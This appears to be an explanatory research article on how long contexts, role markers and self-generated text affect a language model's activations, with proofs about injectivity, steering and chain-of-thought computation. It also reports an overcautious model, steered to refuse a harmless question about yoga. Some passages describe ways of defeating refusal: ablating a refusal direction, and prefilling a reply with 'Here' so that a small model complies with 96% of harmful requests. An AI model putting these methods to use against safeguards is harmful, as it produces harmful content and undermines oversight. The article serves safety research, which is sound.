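# How long contexts and self-generated text change the internal states a language model reaches

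## What is a model's internal state, and how does text set it?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes in its context, which is all the tokens available to it, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The context of a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude includes instructions from the company that runs it, the user's messages, and what the model has written so far. To get from the context to the probabilities, the model computes a very large number of intermediate values, called activations, which together make up its internal state. Some activations track things that matter for safety, such as whether the model is about to refuse a request.

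A safety test is often one short request and one reply. In use, a model may work for hours on a context that is mostly its own output. If such a run produces internal states that no short prompt does, short tests will miss what the model does in those states.

### From tokens to probabilities

Most current chat models are decoder-only transformers, a type of neural network in which each position in the text can draw on earlier positions but never on later ones. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, set out the computation compactly. The model first looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers, the token's embedding. This list starts the residual stream, a running activation at that position to which every layer adds its result. If xᵢ is the residual stream at position i when a layer begins, the layer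 makes two additions:

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ), and then xᵢ(next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ).

Attn is attention, which weighs all positions up to i and brings in information from them. MLP is a small network that works on position i alone. After the last layer, an "unembedding" step turns the residual stream into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. (This leaves out how the model encodes word order and how it rescales activations between steps.)

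For questions about long contexts a shorter formula is more useful. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, write the whole process as a recurrence:

rᵢ = F(r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁, sᵢ; Θ).

Here sᵢ is the token at position i, and r₁ to rᵢ₋₁ are the internal states at the earlier positions. Θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. F is the computation the layers carry out, and its result rᵢ is the internal state at position i. Mishra and colleagues write the formula for one chosen layer, but it is safer to read rᵢ as the activations of all layers at position i, because attention in any layer uses what the layers below computed at earlier positions.

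Because Θ stays the same throughout a conversation, substituting the formula into itself shows that rᵢ depends only on the tokens s₁ to sᵢ. A passage therefore has the same effect on the state whether the model wrote it or someone pasted it in, provided that every token in the context is the same (small rounding differences between computers aside). Researchers call text that the model generated itself "on-policy" and text that someone else wrote and placed in its context "replayed". If on-policy text has special effects, they must come from what models tend to write or from how the context labels it.

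### The generation loop

Suppose the prompt is "The cat sat on the" and each word is one token. The model computes r₁ to r₅, and from r₅ it computes probabilities for the sixth token. In this invented example, they are 0.5 for "mat", 0.2 for "sofa", and the rest spread over other words. The program that runs the model then either takes the most likely token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. Say it draws "sofa".

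"Sofa" joins the context as s₆. The model computes r₆ from this token and the five earlier states, and the most likely next token is "and". Once "and" is added as s₇, the model computes r₇ and draws "purred". The loop continues until the model produces a special token that marks the end.

The earlier tokens determine everything in this loop except the draws. If the first draw had given "mat", r₆ and every state after it would have been different. This process is called autoregressive generation, and it makes a model's output a cause of its later internal states.

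### Who writes the context

A chat model receives the whole conversation as a single stream of tokens. In an older interface from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, developers sent the conversation as one string, with "Human:" or "Assistant:" before each turn. Developers now send a list of messages, each with a role, and a template converts the list into one stream with markers between the messages. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents wide differences in these markers across several model families. In the Qwen models, for example, each message starts with a special token and the name of the role, and ends with another special token.

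OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, defines the message roles. The application sets each message's role, so a user who types "assistant:" into a chat window has still written a user message.

| Part of the context | Who normally writes it | Can an end user write it? |
|---|---|---|
| System message | The company that provides the model; with some providers, the developer of the application | No |
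| Developer message | The developer of the application | No |
| User message | The end user, or an application passing in data | Yes |
| Assistant message | The model | Not in an ordinary chat product |
| Hidden reasoning | The model | No |
| Tool result | A program, such as a web search or a code runner | Only indirectly, for instance through a web page that the model retrieves |

Developers have more freedom than end users to choose the text a model reads. OpenAI lets them send "assistant" messages that the model never generated. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* used to advise developers to write the opening words of a reply and let the model continue. Claude 4.6 and later models reject a final assistant turn that a developer has begun, according to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*. Anyone who runs a model with public weights can write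 any token in any position.

Hidden reasoning, usually called chain of thought, is text that a model writes to work through a problem before it answers. OpenAI and Anthropic show users and developers at most a summary of it. Anthropic also returns an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which developers send back unchanged with the next request. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that, for several recent models, Anthropic also checks that nobody has altered the instructions, tools or messages that came before a piece of reasoning. Anthropic introduced the check to stop competitors from extracting the reasoning to train their own models. The check also prevents outsiders from running experiments on these models that change the earlier conversation but keep the original reasoning.

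According to the same documentation, older Claude models dropped the reasoning from earlier turns once the user sent a new message, while newer ones keep it in context by default, so they take in more of their own text. Tool use also lengthens the context. The model writes a request to a program, the application appends the result, and the model runs again on the longer context, many times over in a long task. However, the context may not include the whole conversation. When a ChatGPT conversation becomes too long for the model to process, OpenAI shortens it, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know.

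Role markers are tokens like any others, so by the recurrence they must affect the internal state. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the same text in an assistant, a user or a system message and compared the activations. In 13 of 25 models with public weights, the activations for the assistant version were distinct from those for the other two. Seven of the 13 could also identify the message as theirs. When asked who wrote the message, one of these, Qwen3.8-27B, answered "you" with probability 0.77 for an assistant message and at most 0.07 for a user or system message. The assistant text did not have to come from the model being tested, so these models are detecting the role label, which is also present when a developer forges an assistant message. The other 12 models showed no such difference, so this is not a general property of chat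 models.

OpenAI gives assistant messages no authority as instructions and directs its models not to let their own previous messages influence how they interpret higher-level principles. This is a goal for training, but under the architecture, earlier output is always part of the computation of every later state. How far training can make that influence harmless is an empirical question.

### Directions, projections and steering

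An activation is a list of numbers, often several thousand, so it can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Many researchers suspect that models represent concepts as directions in this space, with a single property varying along each direction. Arditi and colleagues looked for a direction that corresponds to refusal. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged each set's activations at the template tokens that follow the instruction, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. This gave one candidate direction for each layer and token position. They kept the candidate that best switched refusal off and on in tests with separate prompts.

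The projection of an activation r onto a direction is how far r lies along that direction. If u is the direction scaled to length one, the projection is the dot product r · u, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. In two dimensions, the activation (3, 4) has projection 3 on the direction (1, 0). A projection reduces thousands of numbers to one, which researchers can track through a conversation. What it measures depends on the texts used to find the direction. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), for instance, takes one direction from the end of the prompt and another from the reasoning text.

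Steering means changing activations from outside while the model runs. To add refusal, one replaces r with r + αu, where α sets the strength. To remove it, one replaces r with r − (r · u)u, which turns (3, 4) into (0, 4). Arditi and colleagues did both in 13 open models of up to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction made the models comply with many harmful requests that they otherwise refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous". The direction has a strong effect on refusal, but it may not be the whole mechanism. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) derives separate directions for different kinds of request that call for non-compliance, and treats such interventions as evidence that a direction is relevant, not as proof that it is the cause. Steering also requires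 access to the model's internals, which chat users do not have.

### Three senses of a new state

The claim that long contexts produce internal states that short prompts cannot has at least three meanings, and evidence for one often does not support the others.

A "new" state can mean an exact activation, a particular list of numbers, that no short prompt produces. This test is very easy to pass. Mishra and colleagues build on a proof that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations, so even adding a comma yields a new state. (The next section covers the proof and its limits.) A state that is new in this sense may be extremely close to an old one.

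Long contexts may move activations into a region, or to a point along a direction, that short prompts do not reach. Suppose a harmful request always gives a high projection on the refusal direction on its own, but a low one after a very long conversation. That difference would be real, but only relative to the short prompts that someone had tried. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 tokens, and one of them might also give the low projection.

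Finally, the claim can be that a long context leads the model to behave in a way, or perform a computation, that no short prompt does. This is presumably the claim that matters to most users and regulators.

The answers can come apart because later computation uses only part of what is in an activation. Six of the models that Li and colleagues tested represented their own messages distinctly and still could not say which messages were theirs. There the region differed and the behaviour, on that question, did not. The opposite also happens. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, compared steering with placing up to 128 worked examples in the context, each showing an answer that fits some persona. They model the result as a sum:

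log odds of the persona = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio of the examples.

In their account, steering changes the first term and examples change the second, so either can bring the model to the same total and the same answer. Their predictions correlated at 0.98 with Llama-3.1-8B's answers on held-out cases. They tested only the probability of "Yes" or "No", a small part of what a model does, but this is enough to show that an activation no prompt can reproduce may still lead to behaviour that a prompt can produce. Mishra and colleagues' claim that no real prompt exhibits steered behaviour goes further than their theorem, which is about activations.

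### An older worry: exposure bias

*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) described a mismatch between how these networks are trained and how they are used. During training, a network predicts each token from the true preceding ones, but in use it has only its own predictions to go on, and an early mistake may put it in "a part of the state space it has never seen". The paper proposed replacing some of the true tokens with the model's own during training, and doing so more often as training went on. For image captions, this raised a standard score of overlap with human captions from 28.8 to 30.6. Using random tokens instead of the model's own gave 29.2, so part of the gain probably had nothing to do with self-generated text.

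*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) named the problem exposure bias and argued that it makes errors accumulate quickly. The paper traced the idea of training on a model's own predictions back to 2009 and proposed reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a whole sequence and receives a reward for it. Both papers studied recurrent networks, which carry their history forward in a fixed-size state, whereas a transformer can draw on its states at every earlier position. Reinforcement learning is now a standard stage in training chat models, so current models have had far more exposure to their own text than the networks of 2015.

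The errors may not have to accumulate. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) describes a test in which a transformer continued four kinds of opening: human text, its own text, human text with the words shuffled, and random words. If errors accumulated, the shuffled and random openings should have led to badly distorted continuations, but the samples did not show this. The comparison was qualitative, and the openings were 100 tokens long, about a paragraph.

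## Which internal states can prompts reach, and does length add new ones?

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost surely give a decoder-only transformer different activations, so longer prompts produce exact activations that shorter ones don't. Researchers have only partly answered the harder question of how far a long context can move the activations.

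### Different prompts give different activations

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Nikolaou and colleagues treat the prompts as fixed and the model's parameters as random, because training starts from random parameters. For two prompts s and s′, let r(s; θ) and r(s′; θ) be the final activations at the last token of each, in a model with parameters θ. The squared distance between them is

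h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖².

The prompts "collide", meaning that they give the same activation, only where h(θ) = 0.

The components of these models are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness meaning that near any point, the function equals its Taylor series. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw from a continuous range has zero probability of hitting. For an invented example with one parameter, suppose that one prompt gives the activation 3θ and another gives θ². Their difference, 3θ − θ², is zero only at θ = 0 and θ = 3, so a randomly drawn θ has zero probability of making the two activations equal.

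It is therefore enough to find one setting of the parameters at which the two activations differ. If the prompts end in different tokens, switching off all the layers makes the last activation just the embedding of the last token. If they differ only earlier, a single attention head can be set to copy information from the first place where they differ. So, with probability one, a randomly initialized model gives the two prompts different activations. This remains true after training, because a step of gradient descent can change the distribution of possible parameters but cannot give positive probability to a set of measure zero. Because there are finitely many prompts within a model's length limit, the result holds for all of them at once.

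The theorem requires smooth activation functions such as GELU, initial parameters drawn from a continuous distribution, and a finite number of training steps. Exceptions have to be built deliberately, for example by giving two tokens identical embeddings so that swapping one for the other changes nothing.

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched real models for collisions. They ran 100,000 texts from Wikipedia, web pages, code and other sources through models including GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama-3.1-8B, and compared about 5 billion pairs of last-token activations. They counted any distance under 0.000001 as a collision and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. For two smaller models, they took the ten prompts with the closest activations, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs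 per model, again finding no collisions.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each added token multiplies the number of possible exact states by 100,000. But these states do not seem to keep spreading out as prompts get longer. In GPT-2 Small, the distances between activations rose with length for short prompts and then levelled off, and Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern. This is only weak evidence about long contexts, because GPT-2's context window holds at most 1,024 tokens.

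Since the activations are distinct, an algorithm called SipIt can recover the text from the activations at every position in one layer. It tries candidates for the first token until one produces the observed activation, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position. In a test on GPT-2 Small, SipIt recovered all 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without an error.

### Steered activations lie outside the reachable set

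Mishra and colleagues proved that, almost surely, no prompt produces a steered activation.

The set of all prompts is countable because we can list the prompts of one token, then those of two, and so on. The states that prompts can reach are therefore countable too, so they take up zero volume in the space of activations, where each entry can be any real number. Adding a vector to the activations would produce one of these states only if the result matched it exactly.

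Mishra and colleagues proved this for random steering vectors and for vectors obtained by subtracting one average activation from another, the method Arditi and colleagues used to find the refusal direction. They also considered a vector chosen to produce a reachable state at one token, in which case the steered and natural activations almost surely diverge at the next token.

The result for averaged vectors assumes that no position has the same token in every prompt used for an average. Strictly, this excludes the refusal direction, because Arditi and colleagues read activations at template tokens that are the same in every prompt. The result can probably be extended to this case easily, since whatever both sets of prompts share cancels when one average is subtracted from the other.

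A more serious limitation is that the theorem applies to steering of any strength. If the refusal vector is multiplied by 10⁻⁵⁰ before it is added, the steered activation still lies outside the reachable set with probability one in exact arithmetic. But it is so close to the natural activation that the next-token probabilities are practically the same, so a state can be unreachable with practically no effect on behaviour. Reachable states could also lie very close together even though they are countable. The fractions are countable, and there is a fraction as close as one likes to any real number. To find out whether steering takes a model somewhere that prompts do not, one needs to measure how far the steered activation is from the nearest reachable state, which Mishra and colleagues leave to future work.

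The researchers steered three small models, the largest with about a billion parameters, away from refusal on 10 harmful requests and towards an "evil" persona on 10 questions about subjects such as privacy and career advice. SipIt recovered the prompts from the unsteered activations. It failed at the first token in every case with the steered activations, because no token in the vocabulary matched. When the researchers took the nearest token at each position instead, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model responded to it as if there had been no steering. In the distances they measured, stronger steering did not bring the activations closer to those of any other prompt.

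This test was very unlikely to give any other result, because SipIt assumes that the unknown prompt is as long as the original. At the first position, it therefore has only one candidate per token in the vocabulary, a little over 100,000 for Llama. A longer prompt might come much closer to the steered activations. Mishra and colleagues tried some longer prompts, with up to 64 examples of compliance, but these moved the activations further from the steered ones (discussed in a later section). They acknowledge that such a search cannot rule out that some other prompt does better.

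### What if the input did not have to be tokens?

Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) conclude in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* that transformers are almost always surjective. The apparent contradiction arises because they allow any list of real-valued vectors as input, whereas a prompt can use only the fixed vectors in the model's embedding table.

Their proof uses two features of most current transformers. Each layer first normalizes its input x, which limits its length, and then adds its own result to x:

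g(x) = x + f(N(x)).

A layer turns an input x into x + f(N(x)), where N is the normalization and f is the rest of the layer. Because N(x) has limited length, the length of f(N(x)) is at most some number M. An input x produces a chosen output y if x = y − f(N(x)). The right-hand side is always within M of y, so it maps a large enough ball around the origin into itself. By Brouwer's theorem, a continuous function that does this has a fixed point, a point it maps to itself, and that point is the required x. Applying this argument to each layer, from last to first, shows that any chosen final state can be produced by some list of input vectors. With freely chosen vectors, Jiang and Haghtalab made GPT-2 produce a 37-word sentence from a 2025 *New York Times* article, which cannot have been in its training data.

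Steered states are therefore out of reach because prompts consist of tokens, not because the layers prevent it. In preliminary tests, Mishra and colleagues put up to 15 freely optimized vectors before a request and still could not reproduce the steered reply. This does not contradict the proof, which requires every input vector to be free, because the request itself still consisted of ordinary tokens.

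Jiang and Haghtalab also show that, since each layer adds a limited amount, the whole network can move the vector at any position by at most a constant C. This constant does not depend on the number of tokens, because attention computes a weighted average, and an average of 100,000 vectors cannot be longer than the longest of them. In a token prompt, every position starts from one of a finite set of vectors. Every reachable activation must then lie within C of one of these, so a long context cannot push activations outwards without limit. The proof shows only that C exists. In a real model C may be large, and there may be much space within that distance that short prompts never reach.

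### Rounding makes some collisions unavoidable

The injectivity and non-surjectivity proofs assume exact real numbers, but computers round them. Suppose an activation consists of 4,096 16-bit numbers, or 65,536 bits. There are then at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ different activations, or about 10¹⁹⁷²⁸. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵ⁿ prompts of n tokens. At n = 3,946 there are 10¹⁹⁷³⁰ prompts, which is more than the number of activations, so some of them must produce the same activation. If prompts were assigned activations at random, the first collisions would probably appear at about half that length, as in the birthday problem.

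A search is unlikely to find such a pair. Nikolaou and colleagues compared billions of pairs, but that is tiny relative to these numbers. They also found no collisions in models with parameters rounded to 4 or 8 bits, which is different from rounding the activations.

Despite these collisions, longer prompts have plenty of room to reach new activations, because the 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 tokens can account for only a minute fraction of the 10¹⁹⁷²⁸ activations. The calculation also covers only a single activation at a single layer. When the model computes the next token's activations, it also uses those at all the earlier positions, which grow in number with every token and can still differ between two prompts that collide at the end.

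### How a prefix changes the output of attention

Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. In each head, every earlier token j has a positive weight wⱼ and a value vector vⱼ, the information that token contributes. The head divides the weights by their total so that they sum to one, then uses them to take a weighted average of the value vectors.

Suppose someone puts additional text, a prefix, in front of an existing passage. Let W be the total weight of the old tokens and P the total weight of the prefix. If the old tokens' weights and value vectors stay as they were, the output becomes

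new output = (1 − a) × old output + Σ aⱼvⱼ,

where the sum runs over the prefix tokens, aⱼ = wⱼ / (W + P), and a = P / (W + P) is the prefix's share of attention.

Suppose the old tokens have a total weight of 100 and each prefix token has a weight of 0.5. A prefix of 20 tokens has a total weight of 10 and takes 10/110, or 9%, of the attention. A prefix of 2,000 tokens has a total weight of 1,000 and takes 1,000/1,100, or 91%. The output is then mostly an average of the prefix's value vectors, although no single prefix token contributes much. A single token with a weight of 1,000 would also take 91%, so a short prompt can dominate a head too, but only if it contains tokens with very high weights.

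Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, turned this into a limit on what a prompt of k tokens can do to one attention layer. Suppose one wants the output to point in a certain direction, and the old output has a part of length p at right angles to it. The prompt's value vectors have to cancel that part. If no prompt token can have a weight above w or a value vector longer than v, then k tokens can cancel at most

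k × w × v / W.

If p is larger than this, no prompt of k tokens can produce the desired output. With w = 0.5, v = 1 and W = 100, a prompt of 20 tokens can cancel at most 0.1, and a prompt of 2,000 tokens at most 10. If p is 1, every prompt of fewer than 200 tokens fails.

This proves that length can affect where activations go, not only their exact values. But the proof covers only one layer whose other inputs stay fixed, and it sets w to the highest weight the layer's parameters could allow. In a real model, that weight may be so high that the limit excludes very little.

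### What a prefix cannot change

In the formula above, a prefix shrinks the old output but doesn't otherwise change it. If a head gives one old token three times the weight of another, it still does so after any prefix. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, based a theory of what prompts can and cannot do on this fact. A prefix can add only a mixture of its own value vectors. A prefix of n tokens can therefore push the output in at most n independent directions, so a longer one has more directions available. The prefixes they examined hardly used these directions, because attention was spread over the prefix in nearly the same way whatever text came after it.

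Petrov and colleagues experimented with prefix-tuning, in which training sets the prefix vectors freely at every layer. Such a prefix can do everything a text prompt of the same length can do, and more. They trained a one-layer model to sort digits in ascending order. Retraining all its parameters taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but with a learned prefix of one vector it never sorted a sequence correctly. Prefixes worked well when the model already had the skill. Another model was trained on four tasks at once, with no indication of which one to perform. With the right prefix, it performed the intended task correctly 90 to 98% of the time.

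A prefix could also combine learned skills in new ways. In a 40-layer model, a prefix of 10 vectors gave 93% accuracy on a task the model had not seen, sorting the digits and then adding one to each. Accuracy was 1% on a counting task that required a different skill. These were toy models with very short prefixes. If the pattern holds for large models, a context mostly selects and combines computations the model learned in training.

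The limit on relative weights holds strictly only in the first attention layer. The prefix shifts the activations of the old tokens in that layer, and the next layer computes its weights from the shifted activations. Petrov and colleagues show that the relative weights can then change, though in a more restricted way than retraining allows. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* that the effect is large in deep models. In their experiments with large language models, learned prefixes changed the attention patterns significantly, and longer prefixes changed them more. They instead attribute the weak results of prefix-tuning to the share a, because a long prefix crowds out the input and a short prefix has little effect on a long input.

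Wang and colleagues' measurements support the idea that long contexts can take a model further from its usual states than short ones. But they used optimized vectors rather than text, and a larger average change does not show that every short prefix changes the model's state less than a long one would.

### Forcing an output is not the same as reaching a state

Very short prompts control the next token to a surprising degree. Bhargava and colleagues tested this on Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. They took Wikipedia passages, mostly 8 to 32 tokens long, and chose a target token for each. For each passage, they searched for a prompt of at most 10 tokens that would make the target the most likely next token when placed before the passage.

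| Target token | How often the search found a prompt |
|---|---|
| The token that actually came next in the text | At least 97% in all three models |
| One of the 75 tokens that the model rated most likely | At least 85% in all three models |
| A token from anywhere in the model's ranking, chosen at random | 46% in Falcon-7b |

In some cases, a prompt of four tokens or fewer made one of the least likely tokens the most likely. The true shares may be higher, because a search can fail even when a working prompt exists.

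All these targets are single tokens. For longer outputs, the number of short prompts limits how many replies they can produce. If the model always picks its most likely token, each prompt leads to one reply, so the 10⁵⁰ prompts of 10 tokens can produce at most 10⁵⁰ of the 10⁵⁰⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens. Petrov and colleagues found that the 32,000 one-token prompts for LLaMA-7B led to 24,426 different continuations, whereas varying a single free input vector gave at least 46,812.

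Most of those 10⁵⁰⁰ replies are gibberish, so it matters little that prompts cannot produce them. But the same reasoning, which Petrov and colleagues apply to one-token prompts, also covers useful behaviour. Suppose a user wants to choose the model's answer to each of 100,000 one-token questions. There are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, and giving each set its own prompt requires prompts of about 100,000 tokens. Length adds behaviour here because a longer prompt can hold more information. Similarly, a model can answer detailed questions about a private contract only if the contract is in its context.

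We learn little about a model's internal states from being able to control its outputs, because many states lead to the same next token. The rounding example has 10¹⁹⁷²⁸ activations but only 100,000 possible next tokens, so an even split would give 10¹⁹⁷²³ activations per token. A short prompt may force the same next token as a long conversation but leave the model in a very different state, and the replies may soon diverge.

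When Mishra and colleagues instructed Llama-3.2-1B to copy out a steered reply, it reproduced the whole reply word for word, but its activations at those words still did not match the activations under steering.

They also made models start their replies to 572 harmful requests with the word "Here". Llama-3.2-1B then complied with 96% of the requests, compared with 16% normally and 98% under steering, as measured by a simple check for phrases typical of refusals. In this model, one word of text had almost the same effect as a change to the activations that no prompt can reproduce exactly. A version of Llama-3-8B trained to resist tampering with its activations refused every request when its replies began with "Here", but still complied with 91% under steering.

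## What does a model gain by reading back its own output?

When a model writes 10,000 tokens in reply to a 20-token question, it ends up in the same state as if someone had fed it all 10,020 tokens directly. Generation still matters because people seldom write such contexts and because the model can do calculations along the way that it cannot do in a single step.

### Pasted text gives the same state

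The recurrence from the first section gives the state after a prompt of n tokens and one further token g₁ as F(r₁, …, rₙ, g₁; Θ). This is true whether the model wrote g₁ or someone pasted it in, and the same applies to every later token. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) define generation as applying the same function to the input tokens one by one and then to the tokens the model has written.

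Nothing else carries over from writing the text. If the program drew a token that had a probability of only 1%, the state just before that token reflects the low probability whether the model generated the text or the text was pasted in.

The tokens have to match exactly, including the role markers, and identical text can be split into different tokens. A model may write "unhappy" as two tokens, "un" and "happy", while the program that splits pasted text into tokens may keep the word whole.

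Rounding can also cause small differences. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, point out that the result of a rounded sum depends on the order of addition. If a computer keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Computers usually process a pasted prompt many tokens at a time and generated text one token at a time, which can change the order of addition. The effect is normally tiny, but it can change which token the model picks next when two are almost equally likely.

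A replay experiment in the section on persona drift tests whether on-policy and replayed text have different effects in practice.

### What generation adds in practice

Few users would type 10,000 tokens of reasoning before asking a question. They also cannot write the model's hidden reasoning, so they can only bring the model to the internal states that follow it by getting the model to write it.

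Some text is also hard to supply in a prompt because finding it takes as much work as solving the problem. Suppose a user asks for the prime factors of a 12-digit number, and the model finds them after 3,000 tokens of trial division. A prompt containing the factors would have led to a similar state, but only someone who already knew the factors could have written it.

### How many long contexts can a short prompt lead to?

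Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so each prompt leads to one text, and a run of T steps adds at most T states. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens. After 10,000 steps, these lead to at most 10¹⁰⁰ of the 10⁵⁰¹⁰⁰ possible contexts of 10,020 tokens, or one in 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰. By the injectivity theorem, the final states of these runs almost surely differ from every state that a 20-token prompt gives.

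Greedy decoding therefore moves a model beyond the states that short prompts can reach, but only into a tiny fraction of the states that long prompts can reach. The count does not show whether those few states lie in an unusual region. They come from text that the model rates as likely, so they could be more ordinary than the states most long contexts produce.

Most chatbots draw tokens at random instead. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so in principle any text can follow any prompt. But many systems first discard all but the most likely tokens, which makes some texts impossible, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. If two candidates remained at every step, a run of 1,000 tokens could produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, of the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts. Without such a cut-off, gibberish is possible but extremely unlikely. If each token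 of a nonsense text has a probability of one in a million, 50 such tokens in a row have a probability of 10⁻³⁰⁰.

Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) analysed this in *Taming AI Bots* using control theory, the study of how inputs steer a system. They started from the case of a popular chatbot whose public access was limited in early 2023 because it "gets emotional if it works for too long". A language model has no memory apart from its context, so they define the bot's state as the last C tokens, where C is the length of the context window. This state is text, and it determines the model's activations.

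They call a text reachable if generation can produce it at all. With enough randomness, this covers every sequence, so they also define a narrower set of texts that the model produces with probability at least θ. Since the probabilities of all complete texts add up to one, at most 1/θ texts can qualify for any one prompt, or 100 when θ = 0.01.

A model is controllable, in their terms, if for every meaningful text there is some input that makes the model almost certain to produce it. "Meaningful" means roughly that a person could have posted it on the internet. They also treat texts with the same meaning as equivalent, which makes controllability easier to achieve.

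In a conversation, the user controls only every other turn. Soatto and colleagues simplify this to a user and a model that take turns adding one token each. They prove that the user can control the last few tokens if changing one particular token in the context, with the others fixed, can make the model produce any token in its vocabulary, and each choice produces a different one. Real models almost certainly don't meet this condition, because changing one word in a long conversation usually leaves the next token unchanged.

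Soatto and colleagues also prove a weaker condition that any controllable bot must meet. For every possible next token, some choice of the older tokens must force the bot to produce it while the latest tokens stay fixed. Bhargava and colleagues' searches suggest that this is often possible but do not establish it for every token. Soatto and colleagues conclude that chatbots are controllable, but only by postulating that well-trained models have the required properties. They define precisely what a user would need to steer a model anywhere, but leave open whether real users have it.

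### Why writing lets a model compute more

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of sequential operations to produce one token, however long the input is. It can perform many operations in parallel, but some problems seem to require one step to finish before the next can begin.

Li, Liu and colleagues tested models on one such problem, combining a series of rearrangements of five objects. Imagine five books on a shelf in the order ABCDE:

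| Instruction | New order |
|---|---|
| Swap the first two books | BACDE |
| Move the first book to the end | ACDEB |
| Swap the second and fourth books | AEDCB |

A model that writes down the order after each instruction only needs to apply one instruction to the last order it wrote. With 1,000 instructions, it repeats this step 1,000 times. A model that must answer immediately has to combine all 1,000 instructions within its layers. It could do this in ten rounds by combining the instructions in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. A million instructions would take 20 rounds, but the number of layers does not grow with the input.

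Addition, by contrast, does not depend on the order of the numbers. A model can count how often each number occurs and combine the counts to find the remainder when the sum is divided by 7. No comparable shortcut is known for the bookshelf, and most complexity theorists believe none exists.

In the experiments, small transformers trained to answer immediately usually scored about 20%, the same as guessing among five positions. Transformers that wrote intermediate results before answering solved the task well. To test whether the intermediate results helped only by giving the models more to learn from, the researchers trained a third group to predict the same results but not read them back. This group did much worse than the group that could read them, especially when the models had few layers.

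The text also has to contain something useful. In an earlier experiment, a model that wrote only a row of dots before answering did no better than one that answered immediately. Li, Liu and colleagues explain that when a model writes down a result, the next step takes it as a new input and can process it through all the layers. A dot takes up a position in the context but contains no result for the next step to use.

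The table gives the main theoretical results, where n is the length of the input.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Every problem that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can solve, including the bookshelf, but nothing that needs much more than n² steps |
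| A polynomial in n, such as n³ | Exactly the problems in P, which a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| No limit | Anything a computer can compute |

For an input of a million tokens, a logarithmic number of generated tokens is about 20. They add little because a circuit can try every possible sequence of them in parallel and keep the one the model would have written. If each token is a 0 or a 1, there are only about a million such sequences. Merrill and Sabharwal had proved a looser limit for this case, and Kolaitis and Sengupta list the tighter one.

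For longer runs, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens. A Turing machine is an idealized computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Each token records one step: what the machine wrote and which way it moved. To find out which symbol is at the machine's current position, the model

1. adds up all the earlier moves to get the position,
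2. finds the most recent step at which the machine was there, and
3. reads off what the machine wrote at that step.

The model's own output thus serves as its memory, and attention looks things up in it.

These proofs idealize the transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal assume attention that spreads its weight equally over the tokens it selects, a slightly changed normalization step, and numbers whose precision grows slowly with the length of the text. The claim that writing adds power also depends on the unproved conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than P. If the precision is fixed, however, the gain is certain. A fixed-precision transformer can tell whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s if it keeps a running answer in its output, but it cannot do so for long enough strings if it answers at once.

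The results also apply to inputs that grow without limit, so they do not give the length at which a particular model fails. A large enough model could solve every bookshelf problem of up to 1,000 instructions without writing anything down.

### A language model as a general-purpose computer

The proofs above show that suitable parameters exist. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) proved a result about a model that was already in use, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

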